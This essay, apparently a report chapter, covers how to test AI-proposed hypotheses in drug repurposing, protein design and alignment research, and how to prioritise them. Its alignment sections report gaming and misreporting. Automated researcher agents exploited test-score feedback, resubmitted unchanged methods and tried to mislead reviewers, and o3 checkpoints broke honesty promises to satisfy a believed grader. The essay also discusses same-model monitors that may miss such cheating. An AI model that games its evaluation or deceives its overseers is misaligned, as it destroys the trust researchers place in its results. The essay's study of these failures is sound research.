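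Easy assays also raise the pass rate, because many drugs harm cells at a high enough dose. In the breast cancer study, 12 of the 18 drugs in GPT-4's pairs were toxic to the cancer cells when tested alone, and 11 reduced the survival of the non-cancerous cells. GPT-4 had picked these drugs, so the share among random drugs may be lower. But if 30% of random drugs passed an assay, three or more out of five would pass about 16% of the time. Without knowing how often random drugs pass, nobody can tell whether three out of five is impressive.

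The third problem is unreported failures. As with rediscoveries, the laboratories that happen to see successes are the most likely to publish. Failures can also be missing from a single project's early reports. In February 2025, Gottweis and Natarajan wrote that all the fibrosis treatments suggested by Co-Scientist showed promising activity. Seven months later, the full paper reported that the DNMT1 drug had failed. The team may have tested it after the announcement or left it out of the chart, but anyone who relied on the announcement would have counted no failures.

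### Protein binders: a larger count for a narrower question

Researchers can test many more AI proposals when each test is quick and gives a clear result. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes how two Claude models designed minibinders, small proteins meant to attach to a chosen target protein. Many medicines work by attaching to a protein. The models ran existing protein-design programs, improved the designs over several rounds and selected which ones to make. Outside companies Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience then produced and tested them.

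Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound to their targets, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one design that bound. The binding rate was 22.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 26.7% for Claude Mythos Preview when each worked on many targets at once. It rose to 35.1% when Mythos Preview worked on one target at a time, with more computing time per target. Anthropic says 10–15% is typical for the field.

If the designs were independent, the interval around the overall rate of 27% would run from about 24% to 29%. The true uncertainty is greater because success depended heavily on the target. None of the 90 designs for one bacterial protein bound to it, while the success rate for another target was 90%. A different set of 15 targets could therefore have produced a quite different average. The typical rate comes from a public database covering other targets and laboratories, so it is a rough benchmark rather than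 a control group.

The target RBX1 allows a closer comparison, because Adaptyv Bio had already run a public competition to design binders for it. Mythos Preview's rate was 40%, compared with 3.7% for the 245 designs in the competition. With about 30 designs, the interval around 40% is roughly 23% to 59%, so chance does not plausibly explain the gap. Differences in computing power or in the entrants' experience may explain part of it.

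These figures apply to protein binding and shouldn't be read as a success rate for medical hypotheses. Each design amounts to a narrow claim that one protein binds another, and a laboratory can check hundreds of such claims together. Whether blocking BRD4 would help people with liver fibrosis depends on how the disease works, which a binding test can't show. Anthropic describes a strong binder as only the first step toward a drug. Its report of the experiment is still a good model, since it gives the number of designs tested, includes the failures and mentions a sixteenth target, excluded because the protein clumped together and gave inconclusive data.

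### Designing a fair laboratory comparison

To find out whether an AI system proposes better drugs than the alternatives, a team needs to plan the comparison before anyone sees the proposals.

1. Give the system and a group of human experts the same question, the same catalogue of drugs and the same rules, and don't let either see the other's list. Draw a third list at random from the catalogue.
2. Choose the drugs to test from each list in the same way. If experts filter the AI list, they should filter the random list too, without knowing which is which.
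3. Fix the doses, the measurement and the threshold for success. Include a positive control that has worked in this assay before and a negative control that should do nothing.
4. Blind the assay by coding the samples, so that neither the person running it nor the person analysing it knows which drug is in which sample or who proposed it.
5. Send everything that passes to an outside laboratory, which repeats the test in different cells.
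6. Report every result, including toxic drugs, failed runs and samples that the team excluded.

The random list shows how easy the assay is, and the human list shows whether the AI system adds anything to what experts could do without it. If 40% of the AI system's drugs pass but so do 35% of the random ones, the system has contributed very little. In Owkin's *Towards AI scientists that learn from the lab*, agents searching for genes that change a cell when switched off found 166–185% more of them than random selection did, provided they saw the results of each round.

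Robin's 7.5-fold and 1.75-fold results show why blinding has to cover the analysis as well as the laboratory work. Knowing which sample contains the favourite drug can influence even an honest analyst's decision about which cells to count. Controls protect against other errors. When a positive control fails, as one did in the breast cancer study, the team has to find out whether the assay is broken or the control was a bad choice before interpreting the other results.

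The comparison also needs far more drugs than published comparisons have used. To detect a difference between a 30% success rate for AI proposals and 10% for random drugs, with 80% power at a 5% significance level, the team would have to test about 60 drugs from each list. Distinguishing 30% from 20%, a more realistic gap between an AI system and good human experts, would take about 290 from each. Testing that many drugs is feasible in a simple cell assay but not in animal studies, so comparisons of AI and human proposals will mostly have to be done at the early stages.

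If the proposal includes a mechanism, the team should test it separately. It can try several chemically different drugs against the same target, as Guan and colleagues did for BRD4, or switch off the gene for the target and see whether the effect is the same. It can also remove the target before adding the drug. If the drug still works, it must be acting in some other way.

### AI-proposed treatments in patients

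The clearest case of AI-assisted drug repurposing that reached patients predates current language models. *Baricitinib as potential treatment for 2019-nCoV acute respiratory disease* (Richardson et al., February 2020) proposed treating Covid-19 with baricitinib, an arthritis drug. Researchers at the company BenevolentAI had found it by searching a knowledge graph that machine-learning programs had helped build from the scientific literature. Because people guided the search, the idea was a joint product of the researchers and the software.

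Several randomised trials then tested baricitinib. In the British RECOVERY trial, which compared the drug with usual care in 8,156 hospital patients, 12% of those assigned to it died within 28 days, against 14% of the others. The US Food and Drug Administration approved baricitinib for certain hospital patients with Covid-19 in May 2022.

The trials confirmed that baricitinib helps, but they didn't confirm the original explanation. Richardson and colleagues had emphasised that the drug might stop the virus from entering lung cells. Baricitinib also reduces inflammation, which is why doctors prescribe it for arthritis, and a trial that counts deaths can't separate the two effects. One success also isn't enough to estimate how often such proposals succeed. Researchers proposed many existing drugs for Covid-19 in 2020, and some of the most popular, such as hydroxychloroquine, didn't reduce deaths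 when RECOVERY tested them.

The candidates from GPT-4, Co-Scientist and Robin are at a much earlier stage, with published evidence from cells and organoids but not from patients. Doctors give ripasudil as eye drops for glaucoma, so an early question is whether enough of the drug reaches the back of the eye. Vorinostat would have to be safe enough for long-term use in people whose illness, unlike cancer, may progress over many years. Both questions would arise however the idea originated, and cell assays can't answer them.

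## Testing hypotheses about AI systems in alignment research

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and how to find out whether they do. Researchers test how models behave, look inside them for the causes, and develop training methods that change the behaviour.

AI systems now propose hypotheses for alignment research. For example, one might propose that a chatbot agrees with a user's false belief more often when the user claims to be an expert, that a feature (a pattern of activity inside a model) represents deception, or that a certain kind of training makes a model more honest. Researchers can settle the claim about experts by asking the chatbot enough questions. The claim about honesty is harder to settle, because a model may give honest answers only when it recognises a test.

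Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). People supervised the work that Claude led. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may favour work by a model like themselves. It covers all AI research and development, so it doesn't measure how much alignment research Claude leads or how many of Claude's hypotheses are true. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

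### Telling patterns from anecdotes

Anyone can find a few strange answers by questioning a model for an afternoon. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes such examples from patterns, which predict how a model will respond to a whole class of prompts. An agent that sees an image model generate three orange cats in a row may report that the model favours orange cats, although three images are little evidence. The paper's method, DISCO, requires the agent to test each pattern before reporting it.

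1. The agent proposes a behaviour, such as that the model writes longer recipes for a certain dish in French than in English. The proposal has to specify the prompts, the measurement and the result to expect if the behaviour is absent, all before the first query.
2. The system sends the model a batch of new prompts and runs the test, which gives a p-value.
3. It converts the p-value to an e-value and multiplies that into a running product for the hypothesis, as POPPER does.
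4. The agent chooses what to test next, either a new hypothesis or an unfinished one. In the main experiments, a hypothesis was finished once its product reached 50 or it had received three batches. The agent also abandoned any whose product fell below 0.99.
5. When the budget of prompts runs out, the system decides which behaviours to report.

Suppose the agent has tested 20 behaviours and the target false discovery rate is 10%. In the basic version of the final step, the system can report a group of k behaviours if each has an e-value of at least 20 / (0.1 × k). A behaviour reported alone would need an e-value of 200, while each behaviour in a group of four would need 50.

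Earlier methods of this kind required setting the maximum number of hypotheses in advance. If the agent had planned for 50 and tested only 20, a group of four would need e-values of 125. DISCO uses the number actually tested but restricts what the agent sees. Between rounds, the agent learns only the broad range each product has reached, not the model's answers, so the details of the results can't influence how many hypotheses it tests. A false hypothesis can still reach 50 by luck, and according to the paper, the guarantee should hold about 97% of the time.

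The experiments compared DISCO with methods that let an agent decide what it had discovered. Two tasks involved text: the length of recipes and the use of hedging words. Three involved images, such as the colours of cats. A reported behaviour counted as confirmed if it passed a new test with 100 prompts. Some of DISCO's results include a variant that let the agent see more of the evidence.

| Method | Text: reported per run | Text: confirmed | Text: false discovery rate | Images: reported per run | Images: confirmed | Images: false discovery rate |
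|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model about itself | 7.5 | 1.0 | 93% | 8.1 | 3.6 | 67% |
| Investigator agent | 7.5 | 4.0 | 27% | 8.1 | 3.5 | 53% |
| Investigator agent, with error control added | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2% | 2.7 | 2.4 | 10% |
| DISCO | 7.4 | 7.1 | 0% | 7.1 | 6.9 | 1% |

The paper estimates false discovery rates from the whole spread of p-values in the new tests, so they differ from the shares of reports that weren't confirmed. For every method in the table except asking the model about itself, the false discovery rate is lower than the unconfirmed share, partly because a small but real effect can fail a test with only 100 prompts. Adding error control to the older methods reduced their true discoveries by 36% on average. DISCO mostly avoided that loss. One exception was the task of finding out when a model draws accurate mirror images, where DISCO had about one confirmed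 pattern per run. The investigator agent had two, but it also reported five that weren't confirmed.

On text, 4.0 of the investigator agent's 7.5 reports were confirmed, or 53%, which is the closest figure to a confirmation rate for AI-proposed hypotheses about AI systems. But the confirmed reports concern recipes and hedging, and the rate could be quite different for deception. The confirming tests also used prompts written in the same way as the original ones, so a confirmed pattern might disappear when real users phrase things differently.

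### Association and intervention

Confirming that a model behaves in some way doesn't explain why it does. *EvalRx* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for the causes of a model's mistakes and then tries to fix them. The system first measures many properties of the model's right and wrong answers and checks which are associated with errors, correcting for the number of tests. It then writes one to three hypotheses, each with a plan that can't be changed later. The plan names the affected cases, the expected direction of the effect, the test and the smallest effect that counts. The verdict on each hypothesis can be "supported", "refuted" or "inconclusive".

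EvalRx grades evidence by whether the system only observed an association or also intervened. If a model makes more mistakes on recordings with short sounds, it may be ignoring those sounds, or such recordings may be harder. An intervention would remove the short sound from a recording and leave the rest unchanged. If the answer stays the same when it should change, the model probably wasn't using the sound.

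The distinction is particularly useful for hypotheses about internal features. A feature that is active whenever a model lies might represent deception, or it might respond to subjects that people often lie about. Strengthening or suppressing the feature while keeping the prompt the same would test whether it affects lying. A feature that does affect lying could still have a broader function, such as making the model more agreeable, so the test should also measure what else changes.

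Average accuracy rose by 1.4 to 10.9 percentage points in all 12 combinations of model family and data type (text, images or audio). Three case studies show how the fixes relate to the explanations.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Answers fixed | Answers broken | Explanation supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading charts | 49.2% | 79.7% | 45 | 6 | Yes |
| Sorting words | 12.0% | 25.6% | 22 | 5 | Yes |
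| Understanding audio | 43.0% | 60.2% | 30 | 8 | No |

For audio, the system refuted one of its three hypotheses and could not settle the other two, yet a fix inspired by them worked well. Similarly, a drug can help for a reason other than the one its proposer gave. Liu and colleagues sensibly report the audio result as a repair without a known cause.

The other two explanations have weaker support than the word "frozen" suggests. Liu and colleagues tested them on the same cases that the explanations came from, because a separate set had contained too few examples of each failure in pilot runs. Intervening on those cases produces new answers but doesn't correct for any accident in how the cases were selected. Liu and colleagues tested the fixes on unseen cases, so the gains in accuracy are better established than the reasons for them.

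### Automated alignment researchers

An agent can test a hypothesis about training by training a small model, so it can run the whole cycle of research without waiting for a laboratory. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem, which was how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

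performance gap recovered = (accuracy with the method − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy after training on correct answers − weak model's accuracy)

If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% after training on correct answers, a method that gets the strong model to 75% scores 0.75.

The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000. Two people can't work close to 800 hours in a week, so the comparison shows what the agents achieved with that much time and money, not that they had better ideas per hour. The 0.97 is also probably too high, because the agents could submit predictions for the test data as often as they liked and see the score each time.

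Testing the methods on other tasks showed more clearly how useful they were. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, the latter still twice the human baseline. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code.

One method was also tried on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where it improved the result by 0.5 points, within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it in their technical post as one that had scored 0.78, behind others at 0.93 and 0.97. The best method may therefore never have been tried on the production system. Wen and colleagues suspect that they extracted the strong model's preferences poorly, which would make the failure weaker evidence against the method.

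The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right, so it ignored the weak model. On coding tasks, an agent ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some tried many random starting points and kept the one that scored best, or worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified such entries, but nobody on the team had predicted the tricks. Some shortcuts also worked on the harder problems meant to test whether a method generalised, so that test couldn't expose them.

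### Training away ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a more practical job in an August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures, including deception, leaking private information and sycophancy, which here means abandoning the truth to agree with a user. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing ways to train a small open model. The agents wrote up each method before seeing its result, so they couldn't adjust the rationale afterwards.

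Three to five benchmarks measured each failure, and the agents never saw the test questions. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed, and its overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks would average 55%, but its geometric mean would be only 32%, so neglecting one benchmark greatly lowered the overall score. The evaluators also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

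The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. On another benchmark that the agents hadn't been told about, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. If the methods had no effect, that would happen about once in 1,000 attempts. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

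The researchers used the hidden benchmark to choose which method to test further, so it wasn't a fully independent test. Petri, a tool that simulates situations designed to bring out bad behaviour, provided a cleaner test because nobody had used its scores to choose the methods. The selected methods improved on the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length. But when the agents had only one benchmark to optimise, the result didn't generalise.

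The best agent methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who covered seven of the failures. But each researcher had up to eight hours to write an idea and couldn't revise it after a test. The agents' best result came from roughly 150 attempts. If the scores of 150 equally good methods varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top method would look about 8 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

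The agents' ideas varied little. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach already prominent in the literature. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their scores. Requiring novelty helped with power seeking but worsened the Petri results for sycophancy.

The production trial went better this time. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a copy saved partway through training, and closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. However, Claude Sonnet 5 had optimised the Petri score used to calculate the 65%, so this result lacks the independent check that the small-model results had. The checkpoint had also received some alignment training beforehand, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the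 improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

A monitor that read the agents' records flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, an agent copied a benchmark's format into the training data, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer. Some attempts fell into more than one group. None of the 39 became a reported result. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor noticed, and the monitor that confirmed it was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents.

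### Models that aim to please the grader

All these tests measure a model's behavior, because researchers have no direct measure of its goals. Suppose a training method is equally likely to produce a model that is honest in general and one that is honest only when it expects a reward for honesty. If both kinds of model would pass an honesty test 95% of the time, a pass leaves the odds even, and asking a thousand more questions of the same kind wouldn't change them.

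In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automated, scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A realistic concern is that a model can learn to do what it believes the grader rewards instead of what its developers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to distinguish between these two kinds of model by changing what the model believes the grader rewards.

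Researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other said the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor to be honest. A model that acted only on its developers' wishes would break the promise more often when it believed that the leadership wanted the task finished, while a model that followed the grader would break it more often when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing.

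The test used checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run focused on capabilities, without safety training.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken, grader believed to reward finishing | Promise broken, grader believed to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

With about 300 trials per rate, chance can't explain the increase. The tendency also grew on average across 14 coding evaluations, though more on some than on others. These figures don't describe released models, which go through safety training. But the figures do show that an honesty score can depend heavily on what a model believes about its grader, and that further training can strengthen this dependence.

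Models can recognise a test if the prompt tells them what the grader wants, though that method would be easier. In examples that Højmark and colleagues selected, one model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that, and another treated the stated grader preference as a trap. Reading a model's reasoning also misses some cases where it acts to satisfy graders. The two o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to satisfy them in 39–42%, so in at least 7% of transcripts they did so without mentioning graders.

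The model proposing the hypotheses may share a tendency with the model under study. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that early snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 guessed what a grader would check and adapted their answers to it. The finished version was both researcher and monitor in the experiments on ten alignment failures. If the tendency even partly survived training, the researcher would lean toward fixes that look good on benchmarks, and the monitor might not flag them. There is no evidence that this affected the results, but using a monitor from another developer and having a person read a random sample of the records would make such an effect easier to detect.

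### Planting a known answer

A method meant to detect hidden tendencies has to be tested on models whose tendencies the researchers already know. One way is to train a behaviour into a model, run the detection pipeline on that model without any information about the behaviour, and see whether the pipeline finds it. Unaltered copies of the model serve as negative controls.

Højmark and colleagues tested their method on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and on copies that other researchers had trained to reward-hack. Changing a model's beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour toward the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points on average in the original model and by 86 points in the copies. The method therefore responds strongly to a tendency known to be present. The 33-point shift can't be read as a false-positive rate, because the original model may have some of the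 same tendency.

False reports are difficult to count because training in one behaviour can create others, so an unexpected report about an altered model may be correct. Comparing the altered model with the unaltered copy helps. Suppose a pipeline finds the planted behaviour in 16 of 20 altered models but also reports it in 5 of 20 models that researchers have good reason to think don't have it. A report then multiplies the odds that a model has the behaviour by 0.80 / 0.25, or 3.2. If one in 20 models in ordinary use has the behaviour, only about 14% of the reports will be correct.

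*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* tested several search methods in a simulation where the right answers were known, with artificial "behaviours" hidden in a large space of possible hypotheses. DISCO kept false discoveries below each target from 1% to 20%, while a method that controlled errors only for each hypothesis separately exceeded the targets. With real models, that simpler method had a false discovery rate of about 1%, probably because the agents' guesses about real models were often right, whereas true behaviours were rare in the simulation. All the methods missed most of the hidden behaviours in the simulation, so finding nothing in such a search is weak evidence that a model has nothing to find.

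A planted behaviour may be easier to detect than one that arises by accident, particularly if researchers trained it in with a narrow set of examples. A pipeline must at least find planted behaviours to be adequate, but it could find them all and still miss subtler ones.

### What cheap experiments can settle

Unlike doctors and psychologists, researchers who study models can copy their subject, change one thing in one copy and repeat the experiment the same day. In the work on ten alignment failures, each training run took about 30 minutes on one processor. Running an agent cost roughly $4 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid the human researchers $150 an hour. At such prices, a team can retest every promising result on new prompts, new benchmarks and other models, which makes most of the statistical problems in earlier sections manageable.

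Testing works best for claims about common behaviour in short exchanges. If a model does something harmful in one conversation out of 10,000, testers need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Some failures may appear only during tasks that take an agent days, so Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on them. New kinds of failure may also have no benchmark.

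Low costs also let an agent try hundreds of methods against the same score, which makes it more likely that a method will win by chance or by using a shortcut. The team should therefore spend part of the saving on tests that the agent can't optimise for, such as benchmarks it doesn't know about and models it hasn't trained. To test a claim that training has made a model honest, the team can also change what the model believes its grader wants and check whether it stays honest.

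## Deciding which hypotheses should guide further research

A laboratory with more hypotheses than it can test has to choose among them. Suppose an AI system has produced 200 proposals, 5% of which are true, and the laboratory can run 20 tests with 80% power at a 5% significance level. It can pick the 20 at random, or screen the proposals first and pick from those that pass.

| How the laboratory chooses | Proposals left | True ones among them | True hypotheses that pass the test | False hypotheses that pass the test | Share of passes that are true |
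|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 200 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 46% |
| Lenient screen: keeps every true hypothesis, rejects half of the false ones | 105 | 10 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 63% |
| Strict screen: keeps 80% of the true hypotheses, rejects 90% of the false ones | 27 | 8 | 4.7 | 0.7 | 87% |

The numbers of passes are averages. A laboratory that picks hypotheses at random has about a 43% chance that no true hypothesis passes. If it uses the strict screen first, that chance is below 0.1%.

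The strict screen discards two of the ten true hypotheses. The lenient screen keeps all ten, but its list is so far over the laboratory's testing budget that about eight of them go untested. The lenient screen finds more true hypotheses than the strict one only if the laboratory can run more than 84 tests. A strict screen is therefore better when tests are expensive, while a team that studies language models and can run hundreds of experiments a week loses less by being lenient.

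Screens as good as the strict one may be hard to find. The strict screen multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by eight, whereas the best AI judge of research plans described earlier multiplied the odds that a plan was sound by 2.4. Most laboratories should probably expect results closer to those in the lenient row.

The laboratory can also reserve some tests for replication. If it runs 15 tests after the strict screen and then repeats the four or so that pass, an average of 2.8 true hypotheses and 0.03 false ones pass twice. This finds about two fewer true hypotheses than 20 single tests would, but lets almost no false ones through.

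### Cost, importance and harm

The example treats all hypotheses as equally valuable and all tests as equally expensive. When they differ, a rough formula helps:

expected gain = chance true × power × value if confirmed − chance false × significance level × harm of a false positive

Dividing the gain by the cost of the test shows which tests make the best use of a fixed budget. The figures below are invented and again use 80% power and a 5% significance level.

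| Hypothesis | Chance true | Value if confirmed | Harm of a false positive | Cost of test | Expected gain | Gain per £1 spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar idea | 20% | £1 million | £0.5 million | £20,000 | £140,000 | £7 |
| Unlikely but important idea | 2% | £20 million | £0.5 million | £20,000 | £296,000 | £15 |
| Familiar idea that needs a slow experiment | 20% | £1 million | £0.5 million | £200,000 | £140,000 | £0.70 |
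| Familiar idea that is dangerous if wrong | 20% | £1 million | £10 million | £20,000 | −£240,000 | Negative |

The unlikely idea ranks first only because somebody estimated its value at £20 million. At £2 million, the gain would be about 40p per pound. People tend to overestimate the importance of ideas they like, so someone other than the proposer should make the estimate.

The dangerous idea may still be worth testing. With a significance level of 0.5% and a sample about 70% larger to keep the power at 80%, the test would cost roughly £34,000 and have an expected gain of £120,000. The formula leaves out the value of a negative result, which can be large if doctors or governments already act on the claim.

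### Labels for the state of a claim

A false positive does most of its harm when people act on it, so a funder can limit the harm by tying its spending and public statements to the evidence so far. The scheme below draws on the evidence in the preceding sections, but it is new, and nobody has tested whether it improves decisions.

| Label | What the claim needs | Spending it justifies | Public wording it justifies |
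|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Testable wording and a record of where it came from | A literature search and a few hours of expert time | "An AI system suggested this, and nobody has tested it" |
| Screened | No close precedent found, and a sound plan for a test that could refute it | One test | "We are testing whether..." |
| Passed one test | A pass on new data or in an experiment, with the plan fixed beforehand and every attempt on record | An independent replication | "In one experiment on liver organoids..." |
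| Replicated | A pass by another team that changed the data, materials or method | A project grant, or the next stage of testing | "Two teams have found this in cells, but nobody has tested it in patients" |
| Ready to build on | Several passes by different methods, including in the setting where people will use the claim | Multi-year programmes, new staff and equipment | A plain statement of the finding and where it applies |

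In the example with the strict screen, a hypothesis has a 5% chance of being true when proposed, 30% after passing the screen, 87% after passing one test and 99% after passing a second, independent test. Without a screen, the chance is 46% after one passed test and 93% after two. The same label can therefore correspond to different probabilities, depending on how the hypotheses were screened. A bias shared by both tests would lower the probability after two passes, with or without the screen.

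Each label applies to a single claim, not a whole project. Baricitinib's benefit for patients hospitalized with Covid-19 is ready to build on, but the original explanation for it is not. The claim that "BRD4 drugs prevent scarring in one laboratory's liver organoids" has passed one test, while "BRD4 drugs treat liver fibrosis" has only been through a screen. Much of the exaggeration in announcements comes from applying a narrow claim's label to a broader one.

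A claim should also lose its label if a well-powered replication fails. It then goes back to "screened" until someone explains the disagreement, and funding beyond the next test stops. Paying in stages makes this easier and limits losses from early enthusiasm, which is a risk given how far expert scores for AI ideas fell once Si and colleagues had people carry them out.

Researchers may be reluctant to do the replications. Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology*, model mathematically how scientists divide their time among projects. If language models let scientists work faster, each hour spent perfecting one project displaces more work on others, so scientists do better to refine papers less thoroughly and move on. The same reasoning applies to repeating an experiment. This prediction comes from a simple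 model, not from observation, but it suggests that funders will have to pay for replication specifically rather than assume that time saved elsewhere will go into it.

### Ideas that cluster

Testing each claim carefully doesn't guarantee a good agenda, because the proposals may have covered a narrow range from the start. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, compared the kinds of ideas that people and models have. They took 11,683 papers from machine-learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*, and used a language model to identify four to eight earlier works behind each paper's main idea. They then gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those works and asked each to propose an idea.

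Another model sorted every idea by the kind of gap it addressed and the kind of method it used, with seven categories for each. Its labels agreed well with the ones two of the researchers gave to a sample of 150 papers.

| Kind of idea | Human ideas | Ideas from the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated by a need to connect separate literatures, methods or evidence | 12.1% | 47.1% to 64.2% |
| Uses synthesis or unification as its main method | 5.1% | 22.5% to 38.7% |

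If a laboratory filled its 20 tests with a typical sample of such proposals, nine to 13 would go to ideas that connect existing work, compared with two or three if it sampled human ideas. Connecting separate results is a respectable way to do science, and the Penadés hypothesis did this, but it would leave fewer tests for other kinds of ideas. People were about ten times as likely as two of the models to propose replacing a component of an existing approach, and also more likely to propose separating two things that others had lumped together.

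Giving two models full papers instead of abstracts moved their ideas slightly further from the human pattern. Turning on extended reasoning also moved ideas further from it, raising the share of connecting ideas from 50% to 71% for Qwen3-8B and from 52% to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Poor quality alone doesn't explain the clustering, because Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas still clustered even though they were as specific as the human ones and no more formulaic in their wording.

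Using a second model may not add much variety to the hypotheses. Given the same earlier papers, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced ideas that resembled each other more than either resembled the human idea. Laboratories that rely on different models could therefore test much the same hypothesis without knowing it, which wastes tests and makes it more likely that at least one laboratory gets a false positive.

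The comparison probably exaggerates the gap somewhat. The human ideas had survived months of work and peer review, while the models' ideas were first attempts. Researchers may also think of many connecting ideas that they drop before telling anyone. Chen and colleagues point out that researchers draw on failed attempts and conversations with colleagues, which the models did not have, and that interactive systems might do better.

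### Whether AI narrows what scientists study

Clustered proposals would matter most if they changed what whole fields work on. The best-known evidence that AI has this effect comes from Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*. They found signs of AI use in about 311,000 of the 41.3 million papers they searched in six natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations.

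To measure breadth, they converted each paper's content into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. A batch of AI papers covered a region with a "diameter" 4.63% smaller than that of a batch of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many people were following up on a popular result without building on each other's work. AI papers were concentrated where data were plentiful, and the surge of NHANES papers is an extreme case of this.

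The 4.63% figure compares papers that used AI with papers that didn't. It doesn't mean that science as a whole covers 4.63% less ground, because AI papers were under 1% of the total and could hardly have changed the overall range of topics much. Most of them also used older machine-learning methods, not language models. Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish causation, and scientists may adopt AI more often in fields that were already crowded and rich in data.

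Later studies looked for a narrowing of research topics after language models became popular in late 2022 and mostly didn't find it. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured topic diversity by how much the vocabulary of randomly paired papers overlapped, using 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Topic diversity stayed flat in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but the decline began well before 2022 as the field converged on deep learning.

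In the health and life sciences, diversity seemed to fall sharply after 2022. Most of that drop disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases about licences, data sharing and authors' contributions. Journals had standardised their formats, which made papers look more alike regardless of topic.

In *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) found signs that research was broadening among 775,323 scientists, most of them in biomedicine. In 2025, 35.5% published in a field that was new to them, up from 30.4% in 2022, and papers in the major fields were spread more evenly over about 3,000 topics. Scientists whose writing showed more signs of AI assistance moved between research areas more, but they had already done so before 2022, so AI tools can't fully explain the difference.

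None of these three studies measured whether scientists took their hypotheses from a model. They may count someone who uses a chatbot to polish English as an AI user but miss someone who adopted an agent's idea. Papers also lag behind research agendas, so a hypothesis that an agent proposed in 2025 might not reach a journal until 2027. There is good evidence that lists of AI ideas cluster, but little evidence so far that this has narrowed science. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) finds no consensus on the size of the risk and adds that cautious grant committees can produce the same uniformity without AI.

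Counting topics may also miss the more serious problem. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) warn of an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which scientists believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis but are exploring only those that suit AI tools. Researchers with 200 proposals may think they have covered the field, even though none of the proposals requires fieldwork or long interviews. Messeri and Crockett also describe an illusion of objectivity, in which people forget that a tool reflects the assumptions of its developers and training data.

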